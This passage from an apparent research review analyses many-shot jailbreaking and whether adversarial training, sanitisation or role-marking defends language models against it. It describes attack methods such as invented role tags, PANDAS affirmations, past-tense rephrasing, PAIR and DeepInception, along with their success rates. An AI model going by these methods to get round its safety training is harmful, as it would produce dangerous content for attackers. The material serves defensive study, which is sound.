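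A further experiment by Anil and colleagues helps to explain this. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations at the user tag and at the assistant tag across 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words moved towards those of the roles they stood for, which showed that the model had learned from the conversation which word marked which speaker. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant message, which never occurred in the model's training.

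An attacker who can't use the genuine tags can therefore teach the model new ones with a longer prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation worked so well in their tests partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at learning unfamiliar tags. They expect training to have a clearer advantage over sanitisation in larger models.

Sanitisation doesn't help once a developer has released the weights, so the developer of an open model has to build in any protection beforehand. Even then, anyone with the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning the model again.

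### Marking authorship inside the model

A made-up conversation should have much less influence on a model that could always distinguish its own text from other text. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to help a model do this by adding vectors, or lists of numbers, to its internal representation of each role. One vector came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. They calculated another from the difference between the genuine user and assistant tags, and a third from the difference between text inside user tags and text inside assistant tags.

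They first added the vectors without any further training, at various layers and strengths. Weak vectors had no effect on the attack, while strong ones disrupted both the attack and the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. The model may have treated these unfamiliar signals as noise, so they then added the vectors during fine-tuning, but this brought no reliable gains.

They also tried to teach the model what the vectors meant before training it on the attacks. In one exercise, the model saw a series of random tokens, half with the user vector and half with the assistant vector, and had to repeat only the assistant's tokens. It learned to do this perfectly. It could also identify the assistant's first or last token, but it was poor at deciding whether a marked passage came from the user or the assistant. None of these exercises helped it refuse many-shot attacks. The model could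 use the vectors when an exercise required it, but it did not use them to decide how much weight to give the shots.

The variant that Ackerman and Panickssery rejected as too risky was more successful. It counted some of the fake assistant's answers in the training loss, but only in some of the attacks and only after a certain number of shots. The fake answers were inside the user's message, so in principle the model was learning to predict what an attacker would write. But many-shot jailbreaks work because models confuse such text with their own, and the tests that found no harm might not have covered the situations where harm would appear.

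Later research suggests one reason why authorship is hard to mark. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes the conclusions of a study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which found that models recognise a role by the style of its text as well as by its tags. The study linked the resulting role confusion to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to read. A many-shot jailbreak contains many pages written in the style of an assistant, which could outweigh a label that says "user". It is less certain that role confusion is what makes injections work, and a re-examination on the forum LessWrong, *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, was inconclusive about the cause.

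Other ways of marking roles may do better. *The Illusion of Role Separation* reports that models that had learned to tell system text from user text often relied on shortcuts, either the type of task or how close the text was to the beginning of the prompt. More varied training data weakened these shortcuts but tended to require one patch after another. Changing the position numbers that mark each token's place helped models distinguish the roles more clearly. The experiments dealt with system and user text, so they only indirectly support using this method against fake assistant messages.

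### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to training on attacks with invented tags. This explains well why their model resisted sanitised attacks, but less well why it did better than Anthropic's models on ordinary ones. Anil and colleagues probably trained and tested Anthropic's models on the same dialogue layout, in which case unfamiliar tags can't have caused those models' failure. The invented tags could still have helped indirectly, by teaching Ackerman and Panickssery's model a more general rule about ignoring what a supposed assistant did earlier. Someone could test this by repeating the Llama training without the invented tags and comparing the exponents on ordinary attacks.

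The tests also used invented tags picked at random from a set of plausible ones, as the training had. The good results on sanitised attacks therefore apply to similar tags. An attacker might use a very different layout, such as a play script or a table of questions and answers.

Model size could also have contributed. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from the shots, so training has more to undo. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models on sequences from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on only one. Fine-tuning lowered the models' prior for the other four sources, but larger models needed more of it before their prior shifted. The largest had only 114 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as the Llama model, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of commercial models.

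Size alone does not convincingly explain the training results, however. Before training, the Llama model could learn from the shots. With genuine tags, it gave inappropriate answers to almost all of the 48-shot insult attacks and to nearly half of the attacks with the first set of harmful questions. Training removed this ability. When Anil and colleagues used reinforcement learning on one of the smaller Claude 2.0 models, its exponent did not fall either, though that model may still have had far more than Llama's 8 billion parameters. Size better explains the different results on sanitisation, which depend on how well a model can learn unfamiliar tags.

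The two teams also tested attacks of different lengths. Almost all of Ackerman and Panickssery's tests fell within the range of lengths in their training data, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as those in their training data. Training may protect a model only at the lengths it has seen, in which case both results could be correct.

But this doesn't fit all of the evidence. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 to 10 shots is about two thirds of the distance from 1 to 30. If the Claude models had become immune to attacks of the lengths they trained on, most of the curve would have been flat, and Anil and colleagues would hardly have described the exponent as largely unchanged. So something must have kept the training from working even on short attacks.

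Most of the short attacks may have been too weak to teach the model much. At 8 shots, the finished Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful requests or fewer. By contrast, the 48-shot attacks on Llama succeeded nearly half the time on the first set of harmful questions, so the safe answers in its training data corrected real failures. This explanation also has a gap, because Anil and colleagues trained on harmless questions with harmful answers too, and a similar pattern, the insult attack, works on Claude 2.0 after about 8 shots.

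Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues came closest, with the same attack and the same Llama model, but the two training-based defences they compared, MTSA and MUSE, used conversations with an attacker rather than many-shot prompts as training data. They also measured attack success rates, which can't separate a change in the intercept from a change in the exponent.

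Chen and colleagues measured how each added shot moves the internal representation of a harmful question towards the region of harmless ones, which could also help answer this question. If training only delays the attack, the representation should start further from that region but move just as far with each shot. If training makes the shots less effective, each one should move it a shorter distance. Repeating this measurement on Llama models trained with and without invented tags, on short and on long attacks, would show which difference between the training recipes matters. The tests could also use several hundred shots, which would fit in the model's real context window.

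## Can training on short attacks protect against longer ones?

Training on short attacks should help against longer ones if the additional shots only make the same pattern clearer, because a model that has learned to resist 50 shots would need to learn little more to resist 500. But if each shot pushes the model a little further towards complying, enough of them could overcome any resistance it learned on shorter prompts.

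### Why added shots keep working

The power law that Anil and colleagues found on harmless tasks does not depend on safety training. They measured it on a base model that had not yet learned to refuse requests, the one from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. They used six public question sets, including ones on popular misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns and true-or-false claims. On harmful requests to the finished Claude 2.0, the exponents were similar for very different kinds of content, which also suggests a general mechanism.

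To show how a power law could arise, Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model. Its early layers condense each shot into a list of numbers, vᵢ. An attention head, a component that collects information from earlier positions in the text, then takes the average of these lists:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The later layers see the shots only through hₙ. If the attacker draws the shots at random, hₙ scatters around a long-run average v̄, and the scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Let f(hₙ) be the probability of a harmful answer. Deviations in opposite directions cancel out on average, so the largest remaining effect comes from the square of the scatter, and the expected probability is roughly

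f(v̄) + c/n

where c depends on how much the shots vary and how sharply f curves. This is a power law with an exponent of one, and it approaches the limit f(v̄).

The simplified model suggests that training on short attacks could protect against longer ones. The average of 50 shots is already close to the average of 1,000, so a language model that refuses reliably at 50 shots would encounter almost the same hₙ at 1,000. But Anil and colleagues did not test whether real language models work this way. The simplified model also fixes the exponent at one, whereas the exponents they measured in the Claude 2.0 family vary with model size.

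The effect of model size seems to depend on the task. Anil and colleagues found higher exponents in the larger Claude 2.0 models on the insult attacks. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted a formula that adds a term for the number of shots to a term for model size, so the exponent is the same at every size and only the floor, K, changes. The formula described the results well on TruthfulQA, the set of popular misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not hold for the psychopathy questions, so it gives little reason to expect the same exponent at every size for harmful behaviour.

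A steady effect on the model's internal state can produce a sudden change in its behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples as evidence, much as Arora and colleagues do, and predicts that a model's belief in a pattern follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. If the initial odds of misbehaviour are one in a million and each shot doubles them, the probability of misbehaviour is about 0.1% after 10 shots, 51% after 20 and 99.9% after 30. A developer who tested this model with up to 10 shots would see almost no harmful answers, but with 20 more shots almost every answer would be harmful. The developer could detect the risk from the NLL, which would already be falling steadily over the first 10 shots.

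The same work found that activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, shifts the curve along the axis by changing the initial belief. Safety training did the same in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

### Shots as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues measured the drift towards the harmless region in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and projected it onto the two axes that capture the most variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The states moved progressively closer to the harmless region at 2, 4 and 8 shots, and at 16 they formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side.

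In their reading of the drift as temporary fine-tuning, the shots move the internal state as small training steps on the same harmful answers would. Let Z(x; θ) be the internal state for question x with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on shot i. A step of size η against the average gradient changes the state to

Z(x; θ − (η/n) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/n) Σ ∇Z(x; θ) gᵢ

This is a first-order approximation. It keeps the part of the change that is proportional to η and drops the terms in η² and higher powers. Those terms are negligible only if the step is small and Z changes smoothly near θ.

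The approximation shows how the internal state would change if the shots acted like such a step, but it doesn't show that they do, because the left-hand side already contains the altered weights. To argue that they do, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier mathematical work that rewrites the effect of a context as a change to the weights of one layer. But a context could act like some change to the weights without acting like training on the harmful answers.

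The formula also doesn't easily explain why more shots have more effect. The sum over similar shots grows in proportion to n, but the formula divides it by n, so 16 shots would move the state about as far as one. η would have to grow with the number of shots to reproduce the drift, and with hundreds of shots the step might be too large for the approximation to hold.

The measured drift is stronger evidence than the formula, but a model can cross to the harmless side and still not answer. Qwen's internal states had crossed completely by 16 shots, yet attacks with 32 to 256 shots succeeded less than 40% of the time. The two axes measured, out of thousands, may not capture whatever stopped the model in the other cases.

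*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that repeated shots, and even random dummy text, could get past a model's safety training, and that safe behaviour became less consistent as prompts grew. Random text contains no harmful answers for a model to fine-tune itself on, so some of the weakness seems to come from length alone. Training on 10-shot attacks would teach a model little about resisting the effect of length. Chen and colleagues used their theory to derive a defence, which was to append a safe example to the prompt. It worked well, but it could have done so only because models give weight to the most recent text.

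### Is there always a prompt that is long enough?

An older theoretical argument implies that training of the usual kind cannot protect a model at every length. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that the model still has some probability of showing. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two sources:

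P = p × P_bad + (1 − p) × P_good

Here p is the weight of the badly behaved source in the mixture before the model has read anything. Safety training makes p small. Each sentence in the attacker's prompt that is typical of P_bad is evidence that the text comes from that source, so the source's weight grows.

The required length depends on how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Let β be a lower bound on how strongly each further sentence from the bad source favours it over the good one, measured as an average difference in log-probability. Wolf and colleagues also give each sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and assume that the bad source's average score is never above some negative number γ. Their theorem guarantees that a prompt of

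(1/β) × (log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can push the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε the attacker chooses.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/p) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With the values least favourable to the attacker, 30 and 5, and with ε at 0.1, the formula gives an attack length of about 7 sentences, even though the bad source has a weight of only about one in ten trillion. If further safety training doubled log(1/p) to 60, making the source about ten trillion times rarer still, the attacker would need about 13 sentences. As in the formula of Arora and colleagues, lowering the starting probability makes the required attack only modestly longer.

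Wolf and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the team fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a substitute for P_bad. The copy also wrote the attack prompts. The team estimated a critical length of about three sentences from how the chat model's predictions approached the copy's, and the chat model did start expressing disagreeable attitudes at a similar length. An initial instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment fits the theory, but getting a model to express an unpleasant attitude is much easier than getting it to give detailed help with a crime.

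Their theory also explains why an invented conversation is more effective than a real one. In a real conversation, the model's own replies are mostly well behaved at first, and each one counts as evidence for the good source. The attacker has to supply extra text to outweigh them. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes the assistant's replies too, so the prompt contains no well-behaved replies to outweigh.

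Wolf and colleagues' estimate of β was only a fifth as large for the pretrained model as for the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would help an attacker.

The theorem depends on p being above zero and on the bad source remaining bad after every possible prompt. Training on many-shot attacks targets the second condition. If a model has learned to refuse after any long run of misbehaviour, it no longer contains a source that carries on misbehaving, so the theorem does not apply to it. If it has learned this only for runs of up to 49 shots, it may still contain a source that carries on misbehaving after longer runs. A developer can't use the theorem to determine which of these two models the training has produced. The prompt that the theorem guarantees must also fit into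 the context window.

Some experiments suggest that the effect of added shots can level off. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on Vicuna-7B, Starling-7B and several Llama models. The attack worked on Vicuna and Starling, and worked better when the examples used the models' own chat-template tokens. On the Llama models, adding examples made harmful answers more probable only up to a plateau, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged these models safe even with a very large number of examples. In terms of the power law, K was too high for the attack to succeed.

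Later Llama models have been less safe. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded up to 63.5% of the time. The success rate reached this peak at 64 shots and rose no further with up to 256, which could be a plateau at a much more dangerous level. On Qwen, the success rate kept rising, from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at the longest prompts.

An attack can keep getting stronger with more shots even as each extra shot adds less. This happens when the NLL of harmful answers follows a power law with K at zero. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports clear diminishing returns for attacks in Italian, but the NLL still fell with more shots in every model tested, and the confidence intervals were broad. Success rates can also mislead. In the Italian tests, the small model Gemma 2B gave fewer unsafe responses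 at 32 shots, probably because it could no longer process the prompt and wrote nonsense, which counted as safe.

### The square-root result for suffixes

Fu and colleagues make the most direct argument that training on short attacks is enough, though their argument concerns adversarial suffixes. They conclude that a developer who wants a model to resist suffixes of length M needs to train it only on suffixes of length proportional to √M.

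They proved a version of this for a much simpler system that solves regression problems, a transformer with a single attention layer and without the usual non-linear step that turns attention scores into shares. Each prompt has its own hidden rule, a list of numbers w, and contains N examples (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y = w · x is the correct label. The system must infer the rule from these examples and predict the label of a new x.

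The attacker adds M further examples just before the new x. Their labels are also correct, but the attacker may shift each input by up to a fixed distance r without changing its label. The attacker chooses the shifts that maximise the squared error of the prediction. The system is trained on the worst shifts of M_train examples, and after training the attacker shifts M_test examples. Fu and colleagues could not solve the training problem exactly, so they replaced its loss with a simpler upper bound.

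They found that the trained system's error under attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(…) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the two attack lengths. For an attack of length 120, the part that contains them takes these values:

| Training length | M_test² / M_train⁴ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.002 |

Doubling the length of the attack multiplies this number by 4, while doubling the training length divides it by 16. The number therefore stays the same if the training length grows in proportion to the square root of the attack length.

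These values are useful for comparing training lengths, but they are not error rates, because the bound multiplies them by N² and an unknown constant. With N = 100 honest examples, 0.09 becomes 900 before the constant is applied. The theorem also assumes that neither attack length exceeds a fixed multiple of N. If attacks grow without limit, N and therefore N² must grow too. The square-root rule thus applies to a limited range of lengths, with N held constant.

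Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on the five models: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained each model at six suffix lengths, and they attacked every version with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. This gave 48 combinations for each model and type of attack. If the theory also holds for these models, the attack success rate should rise with the ratio √M_test / M_train.

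Training on short attacks protected against longer ones when the attacker used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the same search method as in training. The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes up to six times as long (120 tokens) by at least 30% in every experiment.

The correlation was much less reliable for the four other ways of generating suffixes. With GCQ it was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen, but zero on Llama-3. With BEAST it was 0.58 on Qwen and a statistically insignificant 0.26 on Llama-3. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to others. Even where the correlation failed for these two attacks, though, training kept success rates at or below 50%. With AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, most models showed little or no correlation, and AmpleGCG's was −0.24 on Qwen. This is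 less worrying, because training had reduced most success rates for these attacks to almost zero, leaving little variation to explain.

Even a high correlation does not show that the square root is the right form, because any quantity that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length could also correlate with the success rate, including the plain ratio of the two. The experiments are good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but much weaker evidence for how the required training length grows with the attack length.

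### Why the theorem does not settle the many-shot case

The theorem covers a different kind of attack from many-shot jailbreaking, although its prompts also consist of examples. In the theorem, the attacker can only shift the inputs by a limited distance, and the labels still follow the hidden rule. A many-shot attacker leaves the questions unchanged and replaces the answers. In the regression problem, this would mean adding examples that all fit a different rule, w′.

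False examples that all follow the same rule, w′, are much harder to resist than limited shifts of the inputs, which add errors to a pattern that is still mostly right. If the system gave equal weight to every example, 10 true examples and 10 false ones would lead it to a rule halfway between the true rule, w, and w′. With 990 false examples, it would be 99% of the way to w′. This would be correct behaviour for a system that is supposed to learn from its prompt, because the false examples agree with each other and nothing marks them as false.

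The theorem also assumes that the prompt contains honest examples. If a many-shot prompt has none, the model's only source of safe behaviour is its training. To resist the attack, the model has to recognise that it should not follow a consistent pattern, and the regression problem has no equivalent of this decision.

The way the simplified system becomes robust is another reason for caution. In the solution that Fu and colleagues derive, the system multiplies what it learns from the examples by a factor that shrinks as r and M_train grow. It becomes harder to mislead because it responds less to all examples, including honest ones. In the extreme case, a system would ignore its prompt and always predict zero. That system would be useless but would still satisfy their bound, because its average error would be V/2 whatever the attacker did, where V is the total variance of the inputs, and the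 bound never falls below 2V. The equivalent for a language model would be to lose the ability to learn from examples at all.

The many-shot experiments do not follow the square-root rule either, if the missing constant is close to one. Training on 10 shots should then protect against about 100, but Anil and colleagues still saw harmful answers become more probable as the number of shots rose to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery's training on up to 49 shots should protect against about 2,400, but they extrapolated that it would fail near 256 shots for one set of harmful questions. A different constant could reconcile these numbers with the rule, but because the theorem is not about harmful answers, it gives no reason to choose one.

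### LongSafety and much longer prompts

One set of training data goes well beyond 49 shots. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled 17,000 examples across eight tasks, including many-shot jailbreaking. The examples average 40,900 tokens, and each ends in a safe response. For the many-shot task, they randomly selected between 10 and 200 conversations from a public dataset of human comparisons between two replies. They used conversations with the rejected replies as the shots and ended with a conversation containing the preferred reply. Rejected replies are often only somewhat worse than preferred ones, so these shots are probably milder than those a deliberate attacker would use.

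The other tasks include harmful statements hidden in long documents, as well as medical and legal questions with reference material. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six models with a limit of 32,000 tokens per example, so many examples can't have been used at full length. Training ran for 1,000 steps of eight examples each, and safety scores stopped improving after about 400 steps.

To see whether the effect extended to longer prompts, they tested the models with limits of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses across ten tasks, before and after training.

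| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.4 → 44.9 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.2 → 46.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 56.0 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

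All six models remained safer than before at lengths beyond the training limit. For five of them, the improvement at 128,000 tokens was at least about as large as at 32,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 1.4.

The test is less demanding than its 128,000-token limit suggests. The test prompts averaged 41,900 tokens, and the longest many-shot prompt had about 57,000 words, so raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens changed few of the prompts. This would explain why the last two columns are so similar. The results support some generalisation from 32,000 tokens to perhaps twice that length.

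The models also chose among prepared responses instead of writing their own, and the score counts only choices of the safe and relevant response. A model could lose points by picking an irrelevant response, which would do no harm. A model that picks the safe response from a list might also still write a harmful answer.

The score that most closely measures many-shot jailbreaking also includes two tasks based on crime novels. After training, the share of safe choices on this combined score rose from 29.9% to 41.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.1% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. These are substantial improvements, but the Llama model still chose the safe option less than half the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data of this kind.

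The researchers also made a short version of the dataset, with the same questions and answers but without the long material before them. They mixed each version with ordinary long-context training data and compared the results on two models. On Llama-3.1-8B, safe choices rose from 43.2% to 50.4% with the short version and 54.5% with the long one. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 51.4% to 59.1% and 63.7%. The short version produced a little over 60% of the improvement on both models, even though its versions of the many-shot examples contained no shots.

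## Does the defence carry over to attacks the model was not trained on?

The defence may carry over to new topics, to new formats of the same attack or to a different kind of attack, and a model could manage one of these and fail at the others. Suppose the developer of the model that must never give away the ending of a novel has trained it on many-shot prompts about novels. An attacker could change the topic to films, or change the format by writing the fake conversation as a play script. They could also try a different kind of attack, dropping the invented exchanges and asking the model to play a librarian who loves spoilers.

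Most of the published evidence comes from models trained on something other than many-shot prompts. It shows what adversarial training in general can do, but it is only indirect evidence of what training on many-shot attacks does.

### New topics and new formats

The model that Ackerman and Panickssery trained resisted harmful questions from two unfamiliar collections about as well as those from the collection used in training. On both unfamiliar collections, the NLL of harmful answers rose slightly as shots were added. But these were easier tests, because even before this training the model resisted them better than it resisted the training collection.

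The team also tried attacks with only four shots, half the minimum in the training data. On one unfamiliar collection, the share of appropriate answers rose from 93–94% to 100%. On the other, it fell from 97% to 92–93%, though with 100 questions that drop could be due to chance.

A new collection may still cover familiar topics, however. All three contain harmful questions of the sort that developers routinely train models to refuse, and their subjects probably overlap. A stricter test would leave a whole category, such as computer crime, out of the training data. It could also use a form of misbehaviour other than harmful answers and insults, since the model was trained on both. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the model learned to ignore any run of bad behaviour or only the two forms it had seen.

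There is even less evidence on new formats, since the invented role tags in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests were of the same kind as those in training. Small changes to the attack can make it much more successful. PANDAS, a stronger version of many-shot jailbreaking, adds affirmations to the invented dialogue and chooses the topics of the shots to suit the request. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the attack success rate on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 74.8% to 96.0% for requests from the public AdvBench collection. They also ran PANDAS against defended models, but none had been trained on the plain many-shot attack, so the results don't show whether resistance to the plain version carries over to the stronger one.

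### From suffixes to other attacks

There is more evidence on transfer between different kinds of attack. Fu and colleagues trained models on adversarial suffixes, then attacked two of them with methods that use no suffix. In PAIR, a second language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary language, reads the target's answer and revises its attempt. DeepInception prompts the target to imagine a fictional scene with further scenes nested inside it. The table gives each attack's success rate on 100 harmful requests, by the length of the training suffixes.

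| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes of 20 tokens or more stopped DeepInception completely on both models. PAIR still worked about half the time on Vicuna, and longer training suffixes made no clear difference. This may be because DeepInception uses much the same wording every time, so a model that refuses slightly more readily can reject nearly all of its prompts, while PAIR keeps rewriting its prompt until something works. Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks with and without suffixes may work through different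 mechanisms, but this doesn't explain why the results differed between DeepInception and PAIR, since neither uses a suffix.

If this is right, a many-shot prompt with randomly chosen shots is more like DeepInception, and testing many selections of shots is more like PAIR.

Training a model against adversarial suffixes does not reliably protect it from prompts that contain examples of compliance. R2D2, a model that the makers of HarmBench trained on such suffixes, was vulnerable to these prompts.

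### From conversations and refusals to many-shot attacks

Two defences, MTSA and MUSE, train the model on conversations with an attacker, and both carried over to many-shot prompts. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many-shot attacks with HarmBench requests succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence, 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and 14.5% with MUSE.

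The number of shots behind these figures is uncertain. Chen and colleagues label them as 32-shot results, but in a separate test of prompt length they report the same rates for the undefended models at 64 shots for Llama and 256 shots for Qwen.

The tests also covered PANDAS and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. On Llama with HarmBench requests, MTSA cut the success of all four attacks by 55% or 56%, and MUSE cut it by 59% to 61%. The similar reductions across attacks are surprising, because a model trained on conversations should do better against Crescendo than against a many-shot prompt if it has learned to recognise a style of attack. The results suggest instead that the models became more cautious in general, which would also explain why the defence carried over at all. But at least a quarter of the many-shot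 attacks on Llama still succeeded.

Even training on plain refusals can help. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make refusals of harmful requests more probable and harmful answers less probable, with no many-shot prompts in the training data. This training reduced the success rate of many-shot prompts strengthened by a suffix search from 16.5% to 3.3%, and that of suffixes alone from 19.7% to 3.9%.

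However, PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after this training. The increase may not be real, because the automated grader overcounted successes. Based on a manual check, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

### Known jailbreaks and a disguised request

Training on a large collection of jailbreaks also gives uneven protection. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench. They trained three versions, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the data. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, but the researchers tested the models only on requests for help with making a bomb. Human judges counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable details beyond what an encyclopedia would contain.

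Attacks similar to those in the training data almost stopped working. A set of 321 existing jailbreaks worked on the original model 4.36% of the time and never worked on the trained versions. PAIR produced 338 answers from the original model that an automated classifier flagged as harmful, but only one from the three trained versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. Wang, Hughes and colleagues did not find this surprising, because PAIR's prompts resemble the known jailbreaks in the training data. PAIR did much better against Fu and colleagues' models, perhaps because those were trained only on suffixes.

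Two other attacks still worked after the training, though less often. One was a handwritten prompt that disguised the harmful request as an ordinary writing task. The original model gave a harmful answer in all ten attempts, and the three trained versions did so in one, five and six. The other attack searched for a suffix to add to the request by changing tokens at random and keeping the changes that made the model more likely to start its answer with an agreeable word. It succeeded 100% of the time on the original model and 97%, 51% and 0% on the trained versions.

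The version trained on the most attack data was therefore the best at resisting suffixes and, if anything, the worst at resisting the disguised request. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that more training made the model more vulnerable to the disguised request, but they do show that the request still succeeded at times after training on thousands of examples.

### Why refusals often fail to carry over

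A harmful request can be disguised by changing only its grammar. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked whether refusal training generalises to the past tense. Their attack turns a harmful request into a question about how people did the same thing in the past.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, used this attack to re-examine refusal training. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned these models on plain harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, using a small dataset of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests and a large one of 5,000 and 30,000.

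Besides the past-tense attack, the researchers tested three attacks that were not in the training data. Jailbreak Chat consists of jailbreak prompts that users shared, Self Cipher combines role play with a few demonstrations, and the persuasive attack uses arguments to get the model to comply. None of the four is a many-shot attack, though Self Cipher comes closest. The table gives their success rates.

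| Attack | 8B, small dataset | 8B, large dataset | 70B, small dataset | 70B, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Self Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

After training on the small dataset, both models refused plain requests, but most of the unseen attacks worked at least half the time. Training on the large dataset made the past-tense attack succeed less often and Jailbreak Chat succeed more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of refusals, because the share of harmful requests also differed, at 24% of the small dataset and 14% of the large one.

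Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that the models know enough to refuse these attacks but don't use that knowledge reliably. To test this, they sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful only if even the best answer was harmful. With eight answers, the success rate on the 8B model trained with the large dataset fell from 50% to 32% for the past-tense attack and from 45.5% to 20.5% for Jailbreak Chat.

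This test is easy to pass. A model that refuses an attack only 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of refusing at least once in 64 answers. Such a model gives little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The models' internal states are more informative. In the model trained on refusals, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary ones, but the unseen attacks were mixed in with the ordinary requests. Wang, Qin and colleagues relate this to an inequality from research on domain adaptation, the study of models that face different data in use than in training. Informally,

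error on unseen attacks ≤ error on training requests + D + λ

where D measures how differently the model represents the two sets of requests, and λ is an error that this kind of model can't avoid. More refusals can reduce the first term. But if the model represents a disguised request as a harmless one, D stays large and low error in training guarantees little. In their view, a short standard refusal is so easy to learn that the model picks up superficial cues and never has to work out what makes a request harmful.

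### Training inside the model

One way to make a defence less dependent on the wording of the attacks is to leave the wording alone and disturb the model's internal state instead. This is latent adversarial training, the main subject of Sheshadri and colleagues' work. Let h be the model's internal state after it reads a harmful request. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ, limited in size, that minimises

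−log p_θ(y_harm | h + δ)

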